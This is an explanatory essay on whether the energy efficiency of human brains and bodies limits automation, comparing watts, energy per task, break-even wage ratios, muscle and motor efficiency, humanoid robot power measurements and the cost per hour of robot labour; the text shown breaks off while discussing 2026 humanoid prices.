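# Human Bodies, Robots and Data Centres: Energy and Cost as a Limit on Automation

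## What does it mean to say that people are more efficient than machines?

Engineers have long compared the energy used by human and machine labour, and AI has brought the comparison into economics. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on about 100. A single AI chip can draw several hundred watts, and technology companies install such chips by the hundred thousand. Some people conclude from this gap that human workers will stay cheaper than machines for at least some work. In the strongest version of this view, they will stay cheaper even after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all economically valuable work, with robots for the physical part.

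Metavert Meditations' newsletter essay *Human vs. Machine* points to how little energy the brain needs to solve hard problems, and suggests that artificial neural networks may therefore take longer to beat humans on cost. An old joke similarly calls man the lowest-cost all-purpose computer "which can be mass-produced by unskilled labor". Its origin is uncertain. Barker, in *The Value of Man (…according to NASA in 1965)*, credits it to NASA, but took it second-hand from the book *Race Against the Machine*.

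### The argument in three steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Human bodies and brains use less energy than machines for the same work.
2. Lower energy use means lower cost.
3. So employers, or AI systems that direct work, will go on using people.

The argument that human energy efficiency limits automation can fail at any of three steps, even if the other two hold. Machines might need less energy than people for a given job. People might need less energy and still cost more, because a wage pays for much besides energy. And people might be cheaper per hour and still lose the work to a machine that does it better or faster. Evidence about power use bears directly on only the first step, so the brain's low power use cannot establish the conclusion alone.

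### Power, energy and energy per task

Power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is power multiplied by time. Electricity companies sell it by the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is 3.6 million joules, the amount a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour. A 100-watt body uses 2.4 kWh in a day, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories, which is an ordinary day's food.

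Efficiency is best measured by energy per task, which is all the energy that a person or machine uses to finish a given piece of work, including failed attempts. A worker that draws little power can still use a lot of energy if it is slow. Suppose a person takes an hour over a job at 100 watts, and a machine does the same job in two minutes at 2,000 watts. The person uses 100 watt-hours and the machine about 67. If half of the machine's attempts fail and it has to start again each time, it uses an average of about 133 watt-hours per finished job, which is more than the person uses.

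Much of the writing on brains and AI does not compare energy per task. The University of Virginia's *Could the Human Brain Hold the Key to Energy-Efficient AI?* contrasts a brain that needs 20 watts or less with data centres that strain electrical grids. Both facts are true, but a data centre serves many users at once, so its total draw does not show how much energy one answer takes. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, claim more carefully that brains manage lifelong learning, adaptive control and flexible reasoning on orders of magnitude less energy than modern AI. Because this comparison covers lifelong learning, it includes the energy-intensive training that produces an AI model.

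The gap can close if we leave out training and count only inference (running the finished model to get work from it). *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains*, a blog post by Anand, considers office tasks like those in GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments for testing its models. A person needs about seven hours for one of these tasks, during which the brain uses around 135 watt-hours. Anand estimates that the best AI agents use 50 to 500 watt-hours for the same task, or about a third of the brain's figure to nearly four times as much. If we count the person's whole body, seven hours take 700 watt-hours, more than the top of Anand's range for AI. The AI figure is a blogger's rough estimate with a tenfold range, so it cannot settle the matter, but it makes the first step of the argument doubtful for office work.

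### What counts as the worker

That last switch, from brain to body, changes the accounting boundary, which defines what counts as part of the worker or the machine. Widening the boundary can increase the figure for a human more than a hundredfold.

The narrowest measure of a person's energy use counts only the brain, which uses 20 watts. The whole body's 100 watts is usually a fairer figure, because the brain depends on the heart, lungs and gut, and many jobs need hands. But people use energy all year and work for only part of it. At 100 watts, a body uses 876 kWh a year. Spread over 2,000 hours of work, roughly a full-time job, that comes to 0.44 kWh per working hour, equivalent to running on about 440 watts while at work.

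People also use energy outside their bodies. They heat homes, drive cars and buy manufactured goods, and their food depends on fertiliser plants, tractors and refrigerated lorries. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman puts total human energy use on the scale of 10^13 watts, or thousands of watts per person. That is a world average, and people in rich countries use more. A still wider count would include the energy used during the years of childhood and schooling before anyone starts work, a point that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has raised in defence of AI's energy use.

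A machine's energy use can also be measured within narrow or wide boundaries. The chip, which corresponds loosely to the brain, sits in a server with memory, networking and fans. The server sits in a data centre that also needs cooling, power conversion and backup supplies. A wider boundary includes the factories that made the equipment and the energy used to train the model. For a robot, the narrow figure covers the motors, and wider ones add charging losses, the computers that control the motion, and the plant that built it. An important difference from people is that any number of copies of a model can share the energy of a single training run, whereas a person's education equips only one worker.

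How much of a person's or machine's energy use to count depends on the decision being made. For an employer hiring someone for an afternoon, only the extra energy the work requires matters, since the person would eat, breathe and heat a flat anyway. For desk work that extra is close to nothing, because a brain uses nearly as much energy at rest as it does when concentrating. For a society dividing a fixed supply of energy between people and machines, all the energy people use in their lives counts. In either case, it is a mistake to count more broadly on one side than the other, as when a brain alone is compared with a whole data centre, or a chip alone with a commuter and their car.

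### The break-even ratio

Suppose the first step holds, and machines need far more power than people. A simple calculation gives a first estimate of how much more they could draw before it mattered to an employer.

A machine's electricity costs its power multiplied by the price of electricity. That cost equals a human wage when the machine's power is the wage divided by the price. Dividing once more, by the power of the human, gives the break-even ratio, which is how many times more power than a human a machine could draw before its electricity alone cost as much as the human's wage:

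break-even ratio = wage ÷ (human power × electricity price)

If electricity costs $0.10 per kWh, the 0.02 kWh that a 20-watt brain uses in an hour would cost $0.002. A wage of $20 an hour is 10,000 times as much, so the machine could draw 10,000 times the brain's power before its electricity cost more than the wage. For the 100-watt body, the ratio is 2,000. The table extends the calculation beyond the body to include an average person's share of the world's energy use, rounded to 2,500 watts.

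| What counts as the person | Power | Cost per hour at $0.10 per kWh | Break-even ratio at a $20 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | $0.002 | 10,000 |
| Body | 100 W | $0.01 | 2,000 |
| Body, with the whole year's energy charged to working hours | 440 W | $0.044 | about 460 |
| Average share of world energy use | 2,500 W | $0.25 | 80 |

The ratio falls steeply down the table, yet the machine's allowance is the same in every row: 200 kilowatts. It has to be, because $20 buys 200 kWh whatever the person's metabolism. Human power enters the formula only as a yardstick. If brains ran on 10 watts instead of 20, the ratio would double and no employer would save a cent. This is the main weakness in the step from energy to cost. At these prices the energy in an hour of human thought is worth a hundredth of one percent of the wage, so a worker's thrift with energy has almost no effect on what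 the worker costs. (People do not run on electricity, of course. A day's food costs far more than the 24 cents that 2.4 kWh would, but the employer pays the wage either way.)

The allowance depends on the wage. Shulman notes that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, and a machine competing with them could draw a megawatt, 50,000 times the power of a brain. A machine competing with a worker paid $1 an hour could draw only 10 kilowatts, or 500 times the power of a brain. So if competition from machines pushed pay down far enough, energy would start to matter, at least until pay fell to the upkeep cost, the cost of keeping a worker alive and able to work.

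Machines may also become more energy-efficient. The 80,000 Hours interview centres on the possibility that AI will one day match the brain and do the work of top professionals on 20 watts. One cent of electricity would then buy five hours of such work, for which a $100-an-hour professional would charge $500. On this view, the brain's low power use is little comfort to human workers, because it shows that a physical system can think on so little energy.

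Published comparisons of electricity costs and wages have gone wrong on small details. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once wrote that few people would be troubled if an AGI server drew 10,000 times the power of a brain, since the electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. Byrnes assumed 12 watts for the brain, 10 cents per kWh and the $14.25 minimum wage then in force in Massachusetts. At those figures the electricity costs $12 an hour, so the claim just holds. A reader redid the calculation with 20 watts for the brain, which raised the server's power to 200 kilowatts. Even at 9 cents per kWh, about the cheapest American rate at the time, the electricity came to $18 an hour, more than any state minimum wage that the reader knew of and well over twice the federal minimum of $7.25.

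Byrnes found that the 12-watt figure for the brain appeared to be 20 percent of an average woman's resting metabolism, or 13 watts, rounded down. The same method gives 17 watts for men, and a 1957 study stated 20 watts directly. Byrnes then cut the multiple applied to the brain's power from 10,000 to 1,000. At 20 watts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour, which leaves room for higher power prices and for cooling.

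The reader also objected to which costs were counted. A machine of this size would be housed in a data centre, with cooling, backup power and security to pay for, and a recent quote for such space was about 40 cents per kWh. At that price, 200 kilowatts cost $80 an hour. The reader still thought that people would build an AGI 10,000 or even a million times less efficient than a brain, if only as a demonstration. But a machine that cost about $60 an hour to run might not change much unless it could do highly skilled work.

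### Costs other than electricity

The break-even ratio counts only electricity, so it sets an upper limit on how much power a machine can draw and still compete on cost. A machine that draws less may still be too expensive, because the ratio leaves out other costs such as repairs. The largest of these is usually capital cost, the money spent on equipment before any work gets done.

Shulman says that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, costs tens of thousands of dollars and may offer computation comparable to a human brain's. It draws up to about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, so its electricity costs up to about 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kWh. If the chip costs $30,000 and runs constantly for five years, the hardware costs 68 cents an hour, roughly ten times as much as the electricity. If it stands idle half the time, the hardware cost of each useful hour doubles.

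A machine at the 200-kilowatt limit would contain about 285 of these chips, and their hardware alone would cost about $195 an hour, compared with $20 for the human. Counting both hardware and electricity, $20 an hour pays for only about 26 chips. They draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly 900 times the power of a brain or 185 times that of a body. On these assumptions, the break-even point is less than a tenth of the figure based on electricity alone. The machine still has a wide margin if one chip or a few can do a person's job, but a narrow one if the job takes dozens.

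Maintenance and errors add to a machine's cost. If a fifth of its attempts fail, each finished task costs a quarter more than each attempt. Someone also has to check for failures, and a $20-an-hour employee who spends six minutes checking each hour's worth of machine output adds $2, far more than the electricity for one chip. Employing a person also costs more than the wage, because employers have expenses such as payroll taxes, sick leave and office space.

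People can therefore be cheaper than AI for reasons that have little to do with the brain's 20 watts. Fortune (2026) quotes Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance at the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence, who says AI still compares badly with human labour on cost because hardware and energy raise AI providers' operating expenses. Lee calls this "a short-term mismatch". His judgement concerns AI spending in general and does not establish which tasks machines already do more cheaply.

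### From lower cost to continued employment

Even where people are cheaper per hour, employers may not choose them. A machine that costs twice as much may be worth it if it makes fewer mistakes or does in ten minutes what would take a person days. Availability also matters, since a machine can in principle work all 8,760 hours of the year. Shulman gives the example of parents who want round-the-clock care for a child. They would need a team of nannies working in shifts, with handovers, whereas one robot could stay the whole time.

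Recent layoffs and AI spending in the technology industry fit poorly with the idea that the cheaper worker keeps the job. Fortune reported that technology companies had laid off more than 92,000 people in 2026 by late April, compared with about 120,000 in all of 2025. Their spending on AI kept rising, although human labour, according to the magazine, was still cheaper. Companies lay people off for many reasons, and these totals do not show how many of the jobs AI replaced. Some firms may also be buying AI at a loss now because they expect its price to fall.

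People who are worse and more expensive than machines at every task might still find work if the machines are needed for more valuable tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage. But a job does not guarantee a good income, since an employer may keep people on because collapsed wages have made them cheap.

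## Do muscles do physical work with less energy than motors?

A muscle turns about 20–25% of the energy in food into movement, while a good electric motor turns more than 90% of its electricity into movement. Over a working hour, though, a humanoid robot and a person use similar amounts of energy, because much of the robot's power goes to electronics, friction and holding itself up.

### From food to movement

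A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in 2.8 kWh, an average of 116 watts, which is slightly above the round figure of 100 watts for the body. More than half of this energy keeps the body alive. Burden (2024), in the supplement to *Why animals can outrun robots*, uses a formula for mammals that gives about 68 watts for a 70-kilogram body at rest, or 1.6 kWh a day. About 1.2 kWh remains for everything else, including digestion and physical work.

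Before muscles can use the energy in food, cells must convert it into ATP, the molecule that powers muscle fibres. Some energy escapes as heat during this conversion, and more escapes when the fibres contract. In the *Science Robotics* review that the supplement accompanies, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) put the conversion of fat to ATP at about 70 percent efficient. They put muscle fibre at close to 30 percent in most animals, and at under 63 percent in the most extreme case. If the 30 percent applies to the energy in ATP, the two stages together are about 21 percent efficient, which fits the usual textbook range of 20 to 25 percent.

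The exact figure depends on what the experimenter counts. Gross efficiency is the work a cyclist does at the pedals divided by all the energy the cyclist uses. Net efficiency leaves out the energy the cyclist would have used at rest, so it is higher. Matomäki, Linnamo and Kyröläinen (2019), in *A Comparison of Methodological Approaches to Measuring Cycling Mechanical Efficiency*, calculated six efficiency measures for fourteen physically active people. The measures fell into three groups that ranked the cyclists differently. High-intensity training also raised the gross efficiency of competitive cyclists in research cited by *Variation in cycling exercise mechanical efficiency in the HERITAGE Family Study*. But values far above the textbook range are suspect. In *Benchmarking the predictive capability of human gait simulations*, simulated muscles reached an efficiency of about 60 percent,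 which the researchers called unrealistically high.

A common rule of thumb is that a fit labourer can keep up about 75 watts of mechanical power through a working day. Over eight hours, that is 0.6 kWh of work. A motor that is 90 percent efficient would use 0.67 kWh of electricity to do the same work, which costs nearly 7 cents at $0.10 per kWh. The labourer's muscles are 20 to 25 percent efficient, so they need 2.4 to 3 kWh of food energy. The labourer also needs 1.6 kWh to stay alive, which brings the total to roughly 3,500 to 4,000 kilocalories a day.

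So a person who eats 2,400 kilocalories could not do this job every day without losing weight. Even if they spent the rest of the day lying down, the 1.2 kWh left after resting metabolism would support only roughly 30 to 35 watts of mechanical power over an eight-hour shift. Many jobs we call physical, such as stocking shelves or cleaning rooms, need far less power than this. The muscle power alone is worth a few cents a day, so employers who still hire people for such work are paying for their dexterity, eyesight and judgement.

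### The price of a kilowatt-hour of food

Food is a more expensive source of energy than electricity. If a day's 2.8 kWh of food costs $5, each kilowatt-hour costs about $1.79, or 18 times the price of electricity at $0.10. Muscles also waste a larger share of their energy than motors do, so a kilowatt-hour of physical work costs $7 to $9 in food, compared with about 11 cents in electricity.

A plainer diet brings the price down. A kilogram of dry rice contains about 4.2 kWh, so at $2 a kilogram the energy costs 48 cents per kWh. Wheat bought in bulk at $250 a tonne, with about 4 kWh per kilogram, costs about 6 cents per kWh, which can be cheaper than electricity. These are round prices for illustration, but they show that most of a grocery bill goes on things other than raw energy, such as processing, transport, shops and taste. Even a labourer who lived on bulk wheat would pay two to three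 times as much as a motor's owner for each unit of physical work.

### From battery to joint

In most humanoid robots, energy passes from a battery through control electronics, a motor and a gearbox to the joint. Burden and colleagues report that motors can be more than 90 percent efficient, about three times as efficient as muscle fibre. But motors reach that efficiency only at favourable speeds and loads, and a robot's joints spend much of their time starting, stopping and holding still.

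The reason is clear from a simple formula for the power a motor draws:

electrical power = (resistance × current²) + (torque × speed)

A motor's mechanical power is its torque, or turning force, times its speed. The motor needs current to produce torque even when nothing moves, and this current heats the windings. The power lost as heat, called copper loss, is the resistance times the current squared. A robot that holds a box still at arm's length therefore keeps drawing power, although it does no mechanical work on the box. Muscles also use energy to hold a load still. A gearbox lets a small motor hold a heavier load with less current, but it adds friction.

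Deniz, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1*, studied how a robot arm uses electrical power. The Unitree G1 is a Chinese humanoid, about 1.3 metres tall, that many research laboratories use. The team put its left arm through about a thousand movements, recorded the electrical power, and fitted a model that divides the power among its causes. On 46 further movements at new speeds, the model attributed 42 percent of the power to copper losses and 38 percent to viscous friction, which increases with speed. Mechanical power accounted for only 10 percent.

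The arm carried only its own hand, so it did little outside work, and the 10 percent figure doesn't apply to a robot lifting boxes. But a joint's efficiency in everyday motion can fall this far below the 90 percent that a motor achieves under good conditions.

The arm's movements also made little difference to the robot's total power use. The whole robot drew 135 watts at rest, and moving the arm changed this by between −5 and 27 watts. The change was negative when the arm moved to a posture that took less effort to hold.

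Part of that resting power runs the computers. *ToddlerBot* (2025), the design paper for a small open-source humanoid, estimates 15 watts for the computer and camera and 60 watts for the motors during walking. Bigger robots that run AI models on board need more computing power. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists motors and graphics processors as the largest power users in humanoids.

### How much power humanoids draw

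Measurements at the battery include all of these losses. *Stay Seated* (2026) tested a humanoid robot that moves around on a wheeled chair. The robot drew 111 watts while standing and 101 watts while seated, though each posture was tested for only one minute. At those rates, its 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours standing and 4.2 hours seated.

*Humanoid Factors* points out that humanoids, unlike wheeled robots, use energy to keep their balance even when idle. But sitting down saved only 10 watts in this test, so most of the standing power probably went to electronics and to holding up the arms and torso.

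Legs make more difference to a robot's power use once it moves. In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared walking with rolling on a 31-kilogram humanoid they had built with feet that turn into wheels. The robot drew 74 watts standing still. At three set speeds between 0.4 and 1 metre per second, it drew 128 to 173 watts walking and 94 to 111 watts rolling. Walking took 29 to 56 percent more power than rolling at the same set speed.

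An arm bolted to a workbench can save more energy, because it has no legs to power and can run from the mains. Its controller still needs electricity, and so do its motors when they hold a posture. But the G1's arm needed less than 30 watts beyond what the robot was already using, so a humanoid at a bench uses most of its power for things other than moving its arms. A fixed arm will usually be more efficient for jobs that never leave the bench.

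The robots in these measurements are small, and most figures for adult-sized humanoids come from manufacturers or outside estimates. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a 2.3 kWh battery that lasts five hours at "peak performance", which implies an average of 460 watts. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd assumes that Tesla's Optimus uses 300 watts, or 3 cents of electricity an hour.

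| Robot | Activity | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2-N (31 kg) | Standing | 74 W | Battery measurement, Ning and colleagues |
| X2-N (31 kg) | Rolling | 94–111 W | Battery measurement, Ning and colleagues |
| X2-N (31 kg) | Walking | 128–173 W | Battery measurement, Ning and colleagues |
| Humanoid on a castor chair | Standing, off the chair | 111 W | Battery measurement, *Stay Seated* |
| Unitree G1 | At rest | 135 W | Battery measurement, Deniz and colleagues |
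| Tesla Optimus | Working | 300 W | Estimate, Todd |
| Figure 03 | "Peak performance" | 460 W | Implied by the maker's battery figures, Figure |

Short battery life is often a bigger problem than the electricity bill. Agility Robotics' Digit, an early factory humanoid, ran for 90 minutes to two hours with loads and then took 50 minutes to an hour to recharge (TBPN Digest, 2025). A factory therefore needed at least two Digits to keep one working at all times. Agility is aiming for more than 20 working hours a day from the next version, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026).

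Other makers cut the downtime in different ways. Figure's robot charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes. Boston Dynamics says the commercial version of its Atlas humanoid does not need to stop when its battery runs low. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the phone maker Honor gave its racing robot two batteries that handlers can swap without shutting it down. A robot uses almost no extra energy while it is on the charger, but an expensive machine sits idle.

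### The cost of moving around

Engineers compare the efficiency of walkers, runners and vehicles by their cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance)

The result has no units. A value of 1 means moving a body one metre along the ground takes as much energy as lifting it one metre. A 70-kilogram person walking at a normal 1.3 metres per second uses roughly 300 watts of food energy, which gives a cost of transport of about 0.34.

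Walking humanoids do worse. Ning and colleagues report a cost of transport of 1.0 to 1.7 for X2-N on foot and 0.3 to 0.7 on wheels, but their walking figures do not match their power measurements. A robot of that weight drawing 173 watts at 1 metre per second should have a cost of transport of 0.57, but they give 1.65. Perhaps the robot covered less ground than its speed setting implied. If it did walk at the set speeds, its cost of transport would be about 0.6 to 1.1. Across both sets of figures, X2-N used roughly two to five times as much energy as a person to move each kilogram a given distance. Slow walking explains part of this, because the robot draws 74 watts just to stand and covers little ground for that power at low speed.

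A better gait can reduce the gap. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, based their method on simple machines that can walk down a gentle slope without motors. They trained a simulated G1 by trial and error, at first with gravity tilted by up to five degrees, as if the robot were walking downhill. They then gradually removed the tilt, so that the robot had to keep its efficient gait on level ground. When they combined this training with recordings of human movement and tested it on a real G1, the forward cost of transport fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

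That figure is close to the human one, but it counts only mechanical work at the joints. In X2-N, the battery supplied 1.8 to 3.6 times as much energy as the joints delivered. If the G1 is similar, its full cost of transport is still at least twice a person's. The hardware result also comes from only a handful of walks for each method.

Robots designed above all for efficiency can use less energy than people. Burden and colleagues give the example of Ranger, a robot that walked 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge. For its weight, it used half as much energy per kilometre as a person walking. However, Ranger needed a smooth track, and a small rock could have tripped it.

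Robots modelled on other animals also move about as efficiently as their living counterparts, according to a review by Shi and Pikul (2025). Each robot should be compared with its own counterpart because larger animals generally use less energy per kilogram to travel a given distance. A dog-sized robot could therefore use less energy per kilogram than a mouse and still be less efficient than a dog.

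### Can animals still outrun robots?

Burden and colleagues asked why animals were so much better at running than robots. They compared the two in five areas: power, frame, actuation (the muscles or motors), sensing and control. The engineered parts were mostly as good as the biological ones or better. Carbon fibre is stiffer and stronger for its weight than bone, and computer cables carry signals with far less delay than nerves. By their figures, motors deliver 1,000 to 10,000 watts per kilogram, while muscle delivers 50 to 350.

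Yet whole animals had greater range and agility than robots, and coped better with damage and rough ground. The team concluded that biology's main advantage is how well its parts work together. To illustrate this, they imagined a cyborg made of the best biological and engineered parts, such as body fat, carbon-fibre bones and fast electronic wiring. They suspected that engineers could not make it run as nimbly as an animal, even in a simulation with unlimited computing and perfect information. Nobody has run that experiment, so this remains their expert judgement.

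Robots have since become much faster. In April 2026, Honor's humanoid Lightning ran the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The men's world record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds, and the previous year's winning robot took more than two hours and 40 minutes. In August, the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds and cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). It also ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds.

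These results overturn part of the 2024 assessment, at least for human runners on flat courses, though cheetahs still sprint faster. They provide less evidence about agility and robustness. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that after its record 100 metres, the robot hit a padded barrier and fell with sparks flying from its waist. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the reporters that the fall raised harder questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and keep working after a mistake.

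In Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Fern is similarly cautious about the half-marathon, treating it as evidence of progress in manufacturing more than in science. A race time also doesn't measure efficiency, since a robot can win while using far more energy than a human runner.

### Where biology still leads

Biology's clearest advantage is in storing energy. Burden calculates that body fat delivers 6.7 kWh per kilogram as ATP, more than 30 times the roughly 0.2 kWh per kilogram from the batteries in running robots. The main review gives a ratio of 50. But muscle fibre wastes about 70 percent of the energy it receives, compared with about 10 percent for a good motor, so a kilogram of fat can produce only about ten times as much movement as a kilogram of battery.

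In the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The race for animal-like endurance in mobile robots*, Yichao Shi says that adding batteries is a poor solution because the robot can then carry less of anything else. Shi's co-author James Pikul says that alternatives such as lithium-sulphur batteries and hydrogen fuel cells are a decade or more from practical use in robots. They might reach tractors or short-range aircraft in five to ten years, if they make economic sense there.

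How much this matters depends on where the work is. A person can walk for days through a forest on body fat and a bag of food, which no battery-powered humanoid can do. But a warehouse has sockets, and as Burden notes in a commentary on the review, *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), the advantage in range disappears once there are places to recharge along the way. The rate at which people can digest food also limits their range, holding a runner to about 40 kilometres a day over 100 days.

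Tendons also save energy by working as springs. They store energy when a foot lands and return it at push-off, so the muscles do less work. Tendon can store more energy per kilogram than steel or carbon fibre, but Kevlar and natural rubber can store even more, so engineers are not limited by materials. Robots mainly lack a body that uses springs as well as ours does. Human ankles, with their long tendons, provide 40 to 50 percent of the positive joint power in walking, according to research cited by Choi and colleagues. In their simulated G1 robot, the ankles provided only 5 to 11 percent of the equivalent work.

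*Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025) provides similar evidence. It compared simulated people and robots making the same movements and found some of the largest efficiency gaps in jumping, squatting and walking in place. The researchers attribute these gaps partly to tendons. However, their simulations left out the forces between foot and floor, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

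Bodies also repair themselves. An animal can recover from a broken bone, and many lizards and insects survive losing a limb. The energy for healing comes from food, so it is already counted in the 2,400 kilocalories. A robot's electricity use does not include the spare parts and technicians it needs to stay in service.

### Energy per working hour

A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses 2.8 kWh. If we attribute all of it to an eight-hour shift, the person uses 0.35 kWh per working hour. A humanoid that draws 300 watts uses 0.3 kWh per hour. If 15 percent of the electricity is lost between the socket and the battery's output, the robot takes 0.35 kWh from the socket, the same as the person.

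The tie is a coincidence of round numbers, and reasonable changes in the assumptions can break it in either direction:

| Assumption | Energy per working hour |
|---|---|
| Person, 2,400 kcal a day, eight-hour shift every day | 0.35 kWh |
| Same person, working 2,000 hours a year | 0.51 kWh |
| Labourer delivering 75 W, eight-hour shift every day | 0.50–0.58 kWh |
| Same labourer, counting only energy above rest | 0.30–0.38 kWh |
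| 300 W humanoid, no charging losses | 0.30 kWh |
| 300 W humanoid, 15% charging losses | 0.35 kWh |
| 460 W humanoid, 15% charging losses | 0.54 kWh |
| X2-N walking, no charging losses | 0.13–0.17 kWh |
| 300 W humanoid, 15% charging losses, plus a 700 W remote AI chip | 1.05 kWh |

A person also uses energy on days off, which raises the total per hour worked, whereas a robot's owner can switch it off when there is nothing to do. An employer might count only the energy a person uses above rest, which for light work can be far below 0.35 kWh per hour. Even if all the energy above rest in a 2,400-kilocalorie diet went into the shift, it would come to about 0.15 kWh per hour.

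A fair comparison has the person and the robot do the same work. The low figure for X2-N comes from a 31-kilogram robot that was only walking. A humanoid would use more energy delivering 75 watts of useful mechanical power all day than standing at a bench. A 300-watt robot that works half as fast as a person needs about 0.7 kWh, including charging losses, to do what the person does in an hour.

Food and electricity are also not quite the same kind of energy. A gas-fired power station burns roughly 2 kWh of fuel for each kilowatt-hour it generates, so counting fuel would roughly double the robot's figure if its electricity came from gas, though not if it came from solar panels, which burn no fuel. Counting fuel would also mean adding what is used to grow and deliver the person's food.

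Plausible estimates fall on both sides of equal energy use, so there is little support for a general rule that human bodies do physical work with less energy than machines. The claim holds for some jobs, especially those that involve a lot of walking over rough ground far from a power socket. It fails for many others, and fixed or wheeled machines use less energy than humanoids wherever the job allows them. The energy is cheap in any case. At the prices above, 0.35 kWh costs about 63 cents as food and 3.5 cents as electricity.

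Remote computing could change a humanoid robot's energy use more than any improvement in its motors. A robot that needed its own 700-watt chip in a data centre would use about twice as much energy for computing as for moving, not counting cooling. If ten robots could share the chip, it would add only 0.07 kWh per robot for each hour of operation.

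## What does an hour of robot labour cost?

A humanoid robot uses about 3 cents of electricity an hour, but its owner also pays for the machine, its repairs, its computing and the people who look after it. At late-2026 prices, a robot that works at half a person's speed costs roughly $50 for each hour of human work it replaces. That is about the hourly cost of an American factory worker and several times that of a Chinese one. The figure depends heavily on how long the robot lasts, how fast it works and how much help it needs, and there is little good evidence on any of these.

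### The cost formula

A robot that costs $10 an hour to run is no bargain if it needs five hours to do what a person does in one. The useful measure is the cost per effective hour, which is the full cost of running a robot for as long as it takes to do what a person does in one hour:

cost per effective hour = (price ÷ lifetime working hours + maintenance + electricity + computing + supervision + integration) ÷ productivity relative to a person

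Every term inside the brackets is in dollars per hour that the robot runs. The first term is the purchase price divided by the hours the robot works before it wears out, excluding time spent charging or being repaired. RethinkX, a think tank that predicts rapid disruption by new technologies, also divides lifetime cost by useful hours, and includes financing in that cost.

Maintenance covers spare parts and technicians. Computing is the cost of running the AI model that controls the robot, whether on board or in a data centre. Supervision is the cost of employing people to watch the robots and help them when they get stuck. If one person who costs $50 an hour looks after ten robots, that adds $5 to each robot's hourly cost. Integration is the work of fitting the robot into a particular workplace, for example by connecting it to the warehouse software, teaching it the tasks and making the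 area safe.

Productivity is speed multiplied by reliability. A robot that works at half a person's speed and gets 90 percent of its work right has a productivity of 0.45. So its cost per effective hour is more than double its cost per running hour, not counting the cost of correcting its mistakes.

Electricity use is easy to measure, and prices are fairly easy to find. Lifetime hours are much less certain because few humanoids have done ordinary work long enough to wear out. Supervision and productivity vary from task to task, and makers have little reason to publish bad results.

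### Todd's estimate

In January 2025, Todd estimated what robot labour would cost if robots could replace people in physical jobs and factories mass-produced them. At the time, humanoids cost about $100,000 each, and makers produced perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd assumed that a thousandfold increase in production would cut the cost to about $10,000 each.

A robot that works around the clock for three years runs for 26,280 hours. At $10,000, the hardware costs 38 cents an hour, which Todd rounds to 40. Todd allows a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which adds another 38 cents. Electricity adds 3 cents, so the total is about 80 cents an hour, excluding the cost of computing.

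Computing was the largest cost. Todd estimated that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens of text a minute (the word fragments that language models process). Video and cross-checking might raise this tenfold, to 180,000 tokens an hour. At the price of o1, then OpenAI's most expensive model, that came to about $10 an hour.

Todd expected this cost to become negligible within six years, because algorithms were becoming about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, $10 would fall to between 1 and 2 cents in six years. Todd therefore expected robot labour to eventually cost less than $1 an hour, and perhaps less than 20 cents if the price of a robot fell to $2,000.

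The estimate is for a future robot that works as fast as a person, never needs a supervisor and almost never stops. For the $100,000 robot available at the time, the same method gives nearly $18 an hour, even assuming that robot could have done the work.

### What humanoids cost in 2026

Some humanoids are already cheaper than the one in Todd's estimate. In June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 model from 39,900 yuan ($5,800) to 29,900 yuan (about $4,350), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a home robot, at $20,000.

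These list prices are a poor guide to the cost of factory work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* notes that Unitree's models under $10,000 have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing, so they are better suited to research and demonstrations.

Robots for industry cost much more. The Chinese maker UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, bringing in 590 million yuan in revenue, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). That is about 640,000 yuan, or $93,000, per robot. Most of the revenue came from custom solutions, so the robots alone probably cost less. The Walker S2, one of UBTech's industrial models, costs about $180,000 to buy or $5,000 a month to lease, according to EMSNow's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor. Is the Technology There?*.

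Figure and Agility negotiate contracts with business customers and, unlike Unitree, do not advertise prices. McKinsey estimates that prototypes typically cost $150,000 to $500,000 each. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026) cites an unnamed leading developer that puts the cost at several hundred thousand dollars.

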